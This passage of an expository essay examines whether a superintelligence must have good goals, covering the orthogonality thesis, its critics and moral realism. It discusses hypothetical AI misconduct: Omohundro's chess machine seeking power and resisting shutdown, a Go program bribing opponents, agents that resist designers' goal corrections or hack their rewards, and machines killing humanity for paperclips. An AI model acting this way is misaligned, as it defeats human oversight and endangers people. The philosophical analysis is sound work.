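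They say that in the first premise people imagine a mind like ours but much more capable, which would have general intelligence and could reflect on its goals. The second premise is only about instrumental intelligence.

General intelligence presumably includes instrumental intelligence, but this doesn't make the argument valid. People at any level of physical fitness can hold any opinion about war, and a good soldier has to be fit, but it doesn't follow that a good soldier can be a pacifist. Similarly, if instrumental intelligence can go with any goal, it doesn't follow that a mind with further abilities can have any goal. The argument needs a single meaning of "intelligence" that makes both premises true, and Müller and Cannon try each meaning in turn.

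### General intelligence in both premises

If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, the orthogonality thesis claims that a mind with all our abilities and more could have any goal. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe because people revise their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do the same.

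They see four ways to resist this conclusion. Perhaps intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, or can but wouldn't, or would reflect but never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. They reject all four because people sometimes do reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly.

Häggström agrees about two of the four. He accepts that a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, since people can, and that it would act on any goal it adopted, because in AI theory a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, which he thinks may depend on its design, but he expects it to change that goal only in special circumstances.

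The human evidence shows that a general intelligence can revise its goals, but this doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is only that some possible minds have bizarre goals. Refuting it would require showing that every sufficiently intelligent mind would give such goals up. It is also unclear how many human changes of mind involve final goals. A student who drops medicine for music may have wanted a satisfying life all along. Häggström suggests that people are flexible partly because they are confused about what they want, and that a superintelligence might not share this confusion.

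In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung replies to Müller and Cannon and offers two explanations of why people might differ from machines. Our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. Or an AI's final goals, unlike ours, may come from a process separate from its reasoning. The first explanation leaves people with very few final goals and excludes most of what they say they live for. The second is more plausible, but it depends on how developers train the AI.

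Müller and Cannon also consider adding to the argument the assumption that no goal is better than any other. A superintelligence that reflected on its goals would then have nothing to discover. They object that anyone who warned of extinction on this assumption could mean only that it was bad by their own standards, and couldn't discuss the matter with someone whose standards were different. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical about objective moral truths, but he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

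### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

The other way to repair the argument is to use instrumental intelligence throughout. Programs that play chess and Go already have this kind of intelligence at a superhuman level, but they don't threaten humanity. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon say that it works within a "frame", which fixes what counts as relevant to its problem.

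In accounts of dangerous machines, the machine always considers things outside the frame of its original task. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a computer told to maximise its chess performance. It realises that it would play better with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and no risk of being switched off. It might then study its opponents' psychology, and perhaps conclude that killing everyone was the safest way to reach its goal. Müller and Cannon think that a machine that can consider all this has more than instrumental intelligence.

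They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is. As the situation changes, she decides which objectives matter now and may withdraw from one battle to win the war.

They then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo, and list thoughts that it would and would not have if the argument for existential risk were right. These are some of them:

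| Thoughts it would have | Thoughts it would not have |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | Winning by better play is more honourable than bribery. |
| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |

Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out the relevance of banks and power switches would stop before seeing the relevance of reflecting on its goals. They write that "the line seems to be arbitrary". They think there may be a range of kinds of intelligence, from the strictly instrumental to one that can question anything, but they doubt that any of these is both general enough to be dangerous and too limited to reflect on its goals.

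### What the Go program could conclude

Häggström answers that the line follows from the program's goal, since bribery and survival are relevant to winning at Go. He can't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he is inclined to regard all intelligence as instrumental.

He also points out that Müller and Cannon's word for these thoughts, "accessible", is ambiguous. A thought may be accessible to a machine in the weak sense that the machine can consider whether the thought is true, or in the strong sense that the machine can also conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence can consider every thought in the table, because people can. But greater intelligence can make a conclusion harder to reach. A very intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese but is unlikely to conclude that it is, because intelligence includes avoiding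 false beliefs.

Whether a superintelligent Go program would conclude that promises are worth keeping therefore depends on what "better" means. If it means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is not better when the number of wins is the same either way, so the program correctly rejects the claim that it is. But Müller and Cannon surely meant "better" in a sense that doesn't depend on the program's goal. Häggström also considers this kind of sense, using the example of killing all humans. Suppose that something is bad if it reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering. The program can then conclude that killing everyone would be bad, but this alone gives it no reason not to do it, since its only goal is to win at Go.

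Some moral-sounding thoughts would be useful to the program. If it needs accomplices more than once, it will learn that people stop helping those who break their promises. It could understand promising very well and keep its word for years, but it would have no reason to keep a promise when it could win just as often by breaking it.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström expects a superintelligence to keep its final goal mainly because it would judge any change by the goal it already has. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. While it is deciding, its goal is still to make paperclips, so it chooses whichever option would lead to more of them. It would make fewer if it came to care about ecosystems, so it keeps its goal. Omohundro had already argued that nearly any intelligent system would try to preserve its goals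 for this reason.

Häggström describes exceptions. In one, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip the captor finds. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it gives up paperclips as a goal.

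Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined this reasoning mathematically. In their model, an agent can choose a new utility function each time it acts. Whether it wants one depends on how it evaluates the future. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and a "hedonistic" agent uses whichever one it will have at the time. In simplified form, they maximise

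$$\text{realistic: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k\, u_{\text{now}}(h_k)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{hedonistic: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k\, u_k(h_k)\Big]$$

Here $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, $u_k$ is the utility function the agent will have by then, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The realistic agent also foresees that a new utility function would change its behaviour. An "ignorant" agent judges by its present utility function but does not foresee this change.

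The paper's example is a chess program that discovers a bug. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that gives full marks whatever happens. Suppose that it has ten games left and would win six of them, but after the change it would play carelessly and win none. If we ignore $\gamma$ and count one point per win, the three agents compare their options like this:

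| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Doesn't care, and may change it by accident |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |

An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), had also concluded that an agent would not choose to change its utility function, but its proof showed only that some optimal agent makes no changes. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal realistic agent avoids changes that would make it worse at its original goal. The same reasoning implies that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistaken goal.

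Skill at finding means is therefore not enough to make an agent keep its goal. A hedonistic agent could predict and plan just as well, yet it would drop its goal at the first opportunity. But this doesn't support Müller and Cannon's argument, because the agent switches to a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy rather than looking for a worthier one. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy it.

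*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires agents to keep their goals. In a simplified version of one of its examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops painting. She never fails to do what her goal at the time requires.

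In a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the online forum LessWrong, a critic answered that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and knows that her choice will prevent one. Southan replied that keeping a goal is usually a sensible way to achieve it, but that abandoning it isn't irrational, since an agent can't fail at a goal it no longer has.

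Who is right depends on what Marian wants. If she wants the wall to be blue, she should prefer to press the button on the first day, because otherwise the wall stays half painted. If she wants only to avoid failing at whatever goals she has at the time, she has no reason to press it. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser resembles the first Marian, because it wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them and whatever it wants later. Southan and colleagues have still shown that the usual argument needs an assumption about the kind of goal an agent has. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says the argument also lacks an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

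### A partly circular reply

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched had never been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, and then pursue that".

He later admitted that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it". It assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which is part of the theory he was defending. He says that assumption could be false if there are moral truths that would move any sufficiently intelligent mind to act on them.

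The circularity is a weakness because it makes his claim impossible to refute. Whenever an agent gives up its final goal, one can say the goal wasn't final. A better argument would show independently that a highly intelligent agent with a stable goal is possible.

The realistic agent goes some way towards this. It plans perfectly by its own standards, it can choose any utility function, and we can suppose without contradiction that it keeps the one it has. AIXI is another example, but Müller and Cannon point out that it cannot revise its rewards. The realistic agent can compare goals, though only by their effects on what it already wants. Müller and Cannon would probably not count this as reflection. The question is then whether an agent with a wide enough view of the world must also be able to reflect in their sense, and be motivated by the result.

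### Whether wider means bring wider ends

An agent takes a wider view of its means when it considers more possible actions. Suppose that a Go program first considers only the set $A$ of legal moves, and later a larger set $B$ that also includes bribery. If $u$ is its utility function, then

$$\max_{a \in B} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a] \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a]$$

because everything in $A$ is still available. If its best move gives it a 90 per cent chance of winning and a bribe gives it 99 per cent, it will pay the bribe. To get this far, it had to learn a lot about people and money. It did not have to ask whether winning was worthwhile, and $u$ is the same on both sides. To question its final goal in Müller and Cannon's sense, it would have to compare $u$ with some other standard, and knowing about more actions doesn't supply one.

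Müller and Cannon's military example fits this analysis better than it fits theirs. The general gives up a battle to win the war, so she changes her means but not her final goal. A general who asked whether the war was just would be evaluating that goal, and many brilliant commanders seem never to have done so. Müller and Cannon also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess so that both enjoy the game. The adult has a wider frame than a chess program, but probably wanted an enjoyable game from the start and did not change a final goal either.

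These examples show an intelligence with a broad range, but not that it needs broad content. Müller and Cannon use "general intelligence" for both. The first premise requires a broad range, because a machine that understands only Go can't escape anyone's control. The premise doesn't obviously require the ability to judge final goals. *General purpose intelligence* defines an intelligent agent by whether it can "effectively achieve its goals in general situations". This definition is narrow in content and broad in range, and it works in both premises.

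The two philosophers resisted this in their answers to readers. They said that a machine would need to be fairly general to be an existential risk, and that so much generality would rule out orthogonality. They also took the orthogonality thesis to mean that an agent can't consider whether a world full of pleasure is better than one full of pain. But Bostrom's thesis is about an agent's goals and doesn't limit what the agent can think about. Dung makes the same point. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers ever written and have no motive to follow their advice.

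In the same discussion, they conceded that they had no theory of how goals are related, and that some goal might have to stay fixed before anyone can judge anything. If so, an agent revises one goal by the standard of a deeper one. People who reflect on their ambitions might be appealing to a deeper wish for happiness or fairness, while a paperclip maximiser that reflected in the same way might find no deeper goal than making paperclips.

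Even if a wider view of means doesn't logically require reflection on ends, it might still lead to it in practice. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, illustrates this possibility with two machines. One wants paperclips for their own sake, while the other has different goals but makes paperclips because aliens pay it a fortune. If the first machine could go on wanting paperclips only by having blind spots that kept it from noticing how pointless they are, the second, which would need no such blind spots, could be far more intelligent. The orthogonality thesis would then be false.

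Existing AI offers some evidence on this. Dung points out that developers train most advanced systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that someone has specified. A system can become excellent at maximising almost any reward, however silly. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles for ever instead of playing as intended, and their skill didn't lead them to a more sensible aim.

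But those programs have a narrow range of abilities, so they provide little evidence about a machine that can also do science and politics. Dung acknowledges that it is an open question whether a wide variety of rewards could produce the ability to solve many complex real-world tasks. If only a few kinds of reward can, broad ability limits which goals a machine is likely to have. He adds that his reasoning may not apply to systems trained in other ways, partly because it is harder to say what their final goals are.

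Reflection would not necessarily lead to a safe goal either. Häggström, following a suggestion from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals until it settles. The orthogonality thesis implies that it could settle almost anywhere. At the other extreme, every machine would end up with the one goal that morality requires. Between these extremes, there may be a moderate number of resting places, some good for us and some not. For example, a machine might decide that paperclips are pointless and turn the earth into computers for doing mathematics. To remove the risk, Müller and Cannon need the stronger claim that reflection leads away from all dangerous goals.

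### The earlier charge of three meanings

James Fodor made a similar accusation in *Critique of Superintelligence* (2018). He found three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all human mental tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He then estimated how likely each of four steps in Bostrom's argument is under each meaning.

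| Step in the argument | All human mental tasks | A single quantity | Means-ends reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rapid intelligence explosion | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd final goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| No change of goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes all four steps likely, and Fodor thinks this defeats the argument. His objection is broader than Müller and Cannon's because it also covers the intelligence explosion. But Chalmers's version of the explosion doesn't depend on a single quantity called intelligence.

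The most questionable entry is in the last column, where Fodor thinks it highly unlikely that a machine with only means-ends reasoning would have all the superpowers. He argues that scientific research, language and social manipulation take much more than skill at planning. This is true of a planner that knows nothing about the world. But a machine that is good at reaching goals in a wide range of real situations has to predict what people will do, and to do that well it will probably have to learn how they talk and what persuades them. As with the Go program, calling the machine's intelligence "instrumental" restricts the purpose of its abilities but not their number.

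Fodor's doubts about absurd goals are harder to answer. Human mental abilities include pondering moral dilemmas, interpreting poetry and examining one's own desires. He finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a mind that did all this very well would see no reason to do anything except make paperclips. History offers some evidence against him, since people with a deep knowledge of literature and philosophy have devoted themselves to terrible causes. But those causes were recognisably human, and there is no known example of a cultivated mind that cared only about paperclips. His doubt is therefore reasonable as a guess about which minds are likely, though it doesn't show that such a mind is impossible.

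### The argument without the word "intelligence"

An argument for existential risk can avoid the charge of equivocation by leaving out the word "intelligence". In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung starts from the claim that, before the end of this century, people could in practice build AI powerful enough to take control away from humanity. He then argues that if people can build such systems, they will, because of incentives and coordination failures. These claims concern what a system can do, so they don't depend on whether the system is called intelligent.

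Müller and Cannon grant that very capable instrumental AI could cause enormous damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. They deny that it would be a general superintelligence, but calling it something else would do little to reassure someone worried about losing control of it.

Their objection does expose a gap in the usual argument. A machine that exceeds us in "virtually all domains of interest" would presumably be better than us at ethical reasoning too, and defenders of the argument can't assume that this ability would not affect its goals. Häggström treats the matter as uncertain. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10 per cent if moral insight never changed a machine's goals, and there is a 30 per cent chance that moral insight would reliably make any superintelligence safe. The risk is then $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ per cent, which is lower but still serious.

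The orthogonality thesis can't justify the 10 per cent in this calculation, because it is only the claim that dangerous combinations of ability and goals are possible. How likely a superintelligence is to have dangerous goals depends on how people build and train it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim and then write as if they had shown that hostile AI was likely. This mistake is separate from using "intelligence" in two senses, and a single definition wouldn't correct it.

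## Whether full intelligence includes moral knowledge, wisdom and empathy

If intelligence is only skill at reaching goals, a superintelligence can have terrible goals. Some writers object that such a machine would lack part of intelligence, such as wisdom, knowledge of right and wrong, or understanding of what others feel. If they are right, a paperclip maximiser might be extremely powerful and still not be a superintelligence.

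### General wisdom

Bostrom's 1998 definition seems broad in content because it includes "general wisdom", but he didn't explain what wisdom was. His 2014 book calls wisdom "the ability to get the important things approximately right" (quoted in organism.earth's *Nick Bostrom*).

Bostrom's 2012 paper on the orthogonality thesis describes an agent that might not be wise in this sense. The thesis seems threatened if there are objective moral facts that nobody could fully understand without wanting to act on them, since a very intelligent agent would presumably understand them. Bostrom answers that an agent could have "impeccable instrumental rationality" and still lack some faculty needed to grasp moral facts.

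Whether that agent would satisfy the 1998 definition depends on what "wisdom" means. It could mean foresight about a plan's consequences, knowledge of what matters morally, or a habit of living by that knowledge. The table applies each meaning to Bostrom's agent and to a machine that knows the moral facts but makes paperclips anyway.

| Meaning of "wisdom" | Agent that can't grasp moral facts | Machine that knows them but ignores them |
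|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Wise | Wise |
| Moral knowledge | Not wise | Wise |
| Living by moral knowledge | Not wise | Not wise |

If wisdom includes moral knowledge, Bostrom's agent probably doesn't meet his earlier definition. The phrase "practically every field" allows exceptions, but wisdom is one of the three fields he names. The agent might still qualify if people can't grasp moral facts either, because it would then know no less about morality than we do, and its better foresight could make it wiser than us.

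Bostrom seems to have thought of wisdom as a kind of knowledge. In 2003 he wrote that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people, to the extent that reasoning and evidence can answer ethical questions. He suggested asking the machine how we would judge an outcome if we had thought about it for a very long time. But he added that its designers would have to choose its motivations. The same paper could therefore include both "general wisdom" and a paperclip maker, since a machine might give excellent moral advice without acting on it.

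A man may give his friends perceptive advice about their marriages and still wreck three of his own. He knows a lot about marriage, but many people would doubt that he is wise. If wisdom includes living by what one knows, the paperclip maker Bostrom described in 2003 is not a superintelligence under his 1998 definition, which requires wisdom.

### Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce describes a "full-spectrum" superintelligence that requires much more than wisdom. It has the abilities that IQ tests measure, but also a unified self, an understanding of other minds, and the ability to reason about many kinds of conscious experience, including dreams. His list of criteria, reprinted on the consciousness website Qualia Computing, also includes the ability to tell the important from the trivial. For example, almost nobody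 can name the weekday of any date or prove the Poincaré conjecture, as Grigori Perelman did, but only the proof mattered much. Pearce concedes that people disagree about what matters.

He thinks that a full-spectrum superintelligence would be benevolent. In a passage that the website published as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), he considers the objection that some sociopaths have high IQs and know that their victims suffer but "just don't care". His answer runs roughly as follows:

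1. What a pain feels like is an objective fact about the world.
2. Intelligence includes representing the world adequately, so a mind that doesn't know what its victims' pain feels like lacks knowledge.
3. A mind that fully represented other people's pain would feel it as its own.
4. No mind can wantonly hurt others if it feels their pain as its own.
5. So a full-spectrum superintelligence would not wantonly hurt anyone.

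The third step draws on mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own body when they see another person being touched. Pearce imagines a far more powerful version that covers thoughts and feelings as well. He contrasts this with a "zombie" computer that has no experiences. It might fill the universe with happiness or misery, depending on its program, and would not understand the significance of either.

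His first two steps are plausible. A colour-blind scientist may know which wavelengths of light people call red, but she doesn't know what red looks like. If experiences are part of the world, someone who knows only their causes and effects doesn't know everything.

The later steps are much weaker, because a mind can know what others feel without caring about it. A doctor who once had a kidney stone knows what her patient is going through without feeling any pain. A torturer who has been tortured may know exactly what he is inflicting and use that knowledge to make it worse. Even a machine that felt every pain it caused might put up with the pain to make paperclips, as a marathon runner puts up with sore legs, or avoid the pain by killing everyone painlessly.

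Pearce also replies that the feeling that the world centres on oneself is a delusion, which evolution gave us because it helped our ancestors survive. A mind without it would have no reason to put its own wellbeing ahead of anyone else's. But that mind could treat everyone equally by caring about nobody, including itself. To get from equal treatment to kindness, Pearce also has to assume that a rational mind would care about wellbeing.

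In the comments on the passage, Gordon Worley objected that Pearce's argument assumes machines would understand others as people do. According to Worley, our empathy comes from modeling other minds with the same machinery we use to model ourselves. A superintelligence might instead predict our feelings with a separate part of its program, without sharing them. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) takes a position closer to Worley's. It proposes that developers build empathy and a sense of self into superintelligence, which would be unnecessary if both came with intelligence.

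Pearce's standard is also far above the human level. By that standard, he says, perhaps all humans are "quasi-sociopaths". So a machine could understand other minds much better than any person does and still not be full-spectrum. Pearce also doubts that a benevolent full-spectrum superintelligence would want humans, whom he calls "omnivorous killer apes", to go on living as they do now. He suggests that it might turn them into something more blissful.

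### Whether moral learning comes with other learning

The philosopher Peter Railton connects intelligence with ethics without requiring a machine to feel anything. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he suggests there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm or unfairness. If so, removing a machine's ethical sensitivity would seriously damage its ability to solve problems. Railton is mainly concerned with the partly intelligent systems already in use, as Kiener notes in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, but his argument would also apply to a superintelligence.

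Railton begins with infants, who learn most of what they know with little explicit teaching. An infant who trusted nobody without proof of their reliability would never get that proof, so she has to start by trusting people and then become more selective. She also has to work out what other people want and believe, because people are the most important part of her surroundings. The same skills help her behave well. By their second year, toddlers will help a stranger finish a task without encouragement or reward. By three or four, children in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or unduly harmful.

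Adults also seem to make moral judgements with general-purpose abilities. Railton asked his students about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. In one version, the student can stop it by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track and be hit and killed. Between 60 and 70 per cent said they should not beckon. In another, the student can wave the workers off the track, but a bystander will see the gesture, step onto the track and die. Here 70 to 90 per cent said they should wave. The students also said they would trust a roommate less if they learned that the roommate had beckoned, but not if the roommate had waved. Railton infers that people judge an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it, which takes the same understanding of others that they use to predict behaviour.

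Railton's evidence about adults who lack moral concern is mixed. Psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. But he grants that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. He answers that exploiting a community of learners is different from building one, and that much of human intelligence depends on such communities. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn faster if they shared their data.

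The car example can also be used against him. Suppose that each of 100 cars meets one new hazard a year. If all of them share what they learn, each car learns about 100 hazards. If one car doesn't share its discovery but still receives the others', it learns about all 100 hazards, while the other cars learn about only 99. A community needs most of its members to cooperate, but one clever member can benefit from the others without contributing. A single superintelligence that had learned from human books and conversations could be in the same position as the car that doesn't share.

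Dung replies to Railton, as he does to Müller and Cannon, that moral ability doesn't determine an agent's final goals. He also points out that Railton never claims every possible superintelligence would be moral, so Railton's view is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis. But his view conflicts with the spirit of the thesis, because an immoral superintelligence is unlikely if moral and other learning develop together.

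Dung's distinction doesn't quite answer Railton, who defines ethical sensitivity as a reliable capacity to "detect and respond appropriately" to what matters ethically. Responding appropriately includes acting. The disagreement is therefore about whether a machine could keep the ability to detect harm while losing the disposition to avoid it. A simple model suggests that it could. Suppose a machine rates each plan $a$ by

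$$U(a) = u(a) + w \sum_i v_i(a)$$

where $u(a)$ is how well the plan serves the machine's own goal, $v_i(a)$ is how well it serves person $i$, and $w$ is the weight that the machine gives to other people. One plan is worth 10 to the machine but costs other people 50 in total. Another is worth 8 and costs them nothing. At $w = 1$, the plans score $-40$ and 8, so the machine chooses the harmless one. At $w = 0$, they score 10 and 8, and it chooses the harmful one. It predicts the harm equally well in both cases.

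The model shows only that such a machine is conceivable. Railton could say that a machine that started with $w = 0$ would never have learned to predict harm so well, just as a distrustful infant would learn very little. This would meet Dung's test for critics of the thesis, which is to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Dung says that neither of the objections he considers attempts this, but Railton's account of infants comes close. Its weakness is that it describes how humans learn, and machines already learn a great deal from text without being raised by caregivers.

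Railton also hopes that superintelligent machines would see for themselves that people are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder". This hope depends on people having something to offer them. He credits cooperation for humanity's spread across the planet, while chimpanzees risk disappearing from the wild. But people spread by cooperating with one another, not with the chimpanzees, whose habitat shrank.

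Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further than Railton and argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn human values and human knowledge from the same texts. Without values to determine what is relevant, any intelligence would face too many possibilities to consider. A plan with 50 yes-or-no choices has $2^{50}$ versions, or about a quadrillion. Living things avoid such searches with built-in preferences. An animal that tastes a bitter berry spits it out without working out whether it is poisonous.

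Heylighen is right that a mind needs preferences to plan in the real world, but they needn't be moral ones. He defines values as "systematic preferences", which would include a paperclip maximiser's preference for steel over sand. Judging what is relevant doesn't require moral preferences either, since a burglar can do it at a glance in a house. Heylighen also thinks people still have to make sure language models apply the ethical values they have learned, so even he doesn't treat learning those values as enough.

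More capable current models tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements. But Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, attribute this largely to safety training. They write that highly capable models without such training don't show the same agreement.

### The "Moral Realism Tall Order"

A superintelligence would have to be moral if three claims were all true:

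1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them.
3. Any such mind that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but accepts that it would defeat most of his reasons for expecting a paperclip maximiser to keep its goal.

If there are no objective moral truths, a superintelligence could know everything about human morality and make no mistake by ignoring it. Philosophers who deny that such truths exist disagree about what moral statements are. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes moral error theory, which holds that moral statements are systematically false. Other philosophers think they express attitudes. Simon Blackburn, whom Häggström quotes, holds a view of this kind and is as certain as any believer in moral truths that it is wrong to stomp on babies. But if his certainty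 rests on human attitudes, a machine with different attitudes would have no reason to share it.

If the second claim is false, a superintelligence might never learn some moral truths. Defenders of the claim compare morality with mathematics. They argue that a machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus, and would know that no bachelor is married. People learn such things by reasoning rather than observation, and the same kind of reasoning might reveal moral truths too. People can also imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, but they would still expect a superintelligence to accept it. Likewise, imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't show that a real superintelligence would fail to notice that pleasure, unlike paperclips, is worth pursuing.

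The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect, because a person can hold a terrible moral view without any contradiction, whereas someone who denies a theorem will eventually contradict an axiom. Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. The man has no false beliefs about pain, time or the calendar, so being cleverer wouldn't necessarily make him care. If reasoning only makes a mind's views more consistent, a mind that starts with strange values may end up with values that are consistent but still strange.

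Defenders reply that reasoning can also give new insight. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, yet people came to reject some of the instincts it gave them. This is some evidence that a mind can outgrow the tendencies it was given. But people started with sympathy for one another, and a machine might not.

Aaronson offers historical evidence that intelligence brings moral insight. As Dung reports it, very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception, and most outstanding researchers left. But many of those who left were Jewish, and the regime had driven them from their posts, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose it.

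Without the third claim, a superintelligence could know that killing people is wrong and do it anyway. Internalism is the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them. If it is true, a machine that sincerely judges that it ought to spare humanity must have some motivation to do so. But *Meta-ethics and AI* defines the view as requiring only "at least a minimal motivation". A machine whose desire to spare us had a strength of 1 and whose desire for paperclips had a strength of 1,000 would meet that definition and still kill us to make paperclips. Bostrom similarly notes that a strong enough standing desire could override whatever motivation comes from moral beliefs. Many internalists also limit their claim to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither.

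Dung argues that even if strong internalism is true, that would not make a superintelligence moral. He considers an "amoralist", a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers about right and wrong but has no desire to do what is right. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they say that when she writes "killing is wrong", she isn't making a genuine moral judgement, because she doesn't mean the words in the usual way. Similarly, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that the superintelligence wasn't sincere, which Dung says "is not comforting".

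The claims that the objection relies on are fairly popular among specialists. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of philosophers who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Between 6 and 41 per cent must therefore hold both views. If the views were unrelated, the figure would be about $0.65 \times 0.41 \approx 27$ per cent. Dung thinks that moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. The survey did not cover whether moral truths can be known, but Dung says that few philosophers in current debates doubt that they can.

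Even if all three claims are true, a superintelligence might not spare us. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow objective moral truths whether or not its designers wanted it to. Häggström gives an extreme example from Bostrom's 2014 book, in which the one true morality is to maximise pleasure. A moral superintelligence would then turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are nowhere near that arrangement, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggests letting the machine convert almost the whole accessible universe but keeping the Milky Way for ourselves, if we can still choose its goals.

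### Goodness by definition

If superintelligence is defined as a mind that far surpasses us in everything, including goodness, then an evil superintelligence is impossible by definition. But the definition doesn't rule out an evil mind that far surpasses us in everything else, just as defining a driver as someone who never speeds wouldn't stop people from speeding.

One can check whether an argument depends on a definition in this way by giving the dangerous machine a neutral name, such as "supercapable machine", and seeing whether the argument still rules it out. Pearce's argument doesn't rule it out. In a reply to Worley, a commenter called algekalipso who defended Pearce's view granted that a "zombie AI" could "take over the world". Such a machine would miss much about conscious experience, so it wouldn't be a full-spectrum superintelligence, but we would be no safer. The argument from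 strong internalism doesn't rule out the machine either, since it denies only that an immoral machine makes genuine moral judgements.

Railton's argument is stronger. If learning to solve problems requires learning to care about others, the supercapable machine is unlikely, whatever anyone calls it. The Moral Realism Tall Order would also rule it out if "sufficiently intelligent" meant sufficiently good at solving problems. Both are claims about how minds work, and adding goodness to the definition of superintelligence gives no evidence for either.

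A broad definition can still be useful, because someone deciding which minds are worth building has good reason to ask for wisdom and empathy as well as skill. But a mind with those qualities may do worse at reaching some goals. The Go program in the earlier example could win more often by paying a bribe. A moral machine would refuse and win less often, so a test that counted only wins would rate it as less intelligent. For the same reason, a moral superintelligence might lose a conflict with an unscrupulous machine that was no better at planning.

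A broad definition can also encourage people's mistaken tendency to infer morality from intelligence. Myers and Everett examined this tendency in nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. In one, participants read about either an AI or a man who suddenly became far more intelligent. The instructions defined "intelligence" as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. Participants still expected both the AI and the man to become more motivated to help others, avoid harm and be fair, and they expected a larger change in the AI. In another study, a similar jump in intelligence made people trust the AI more, but not the man.

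## Whether a superintelligence could misread what people want

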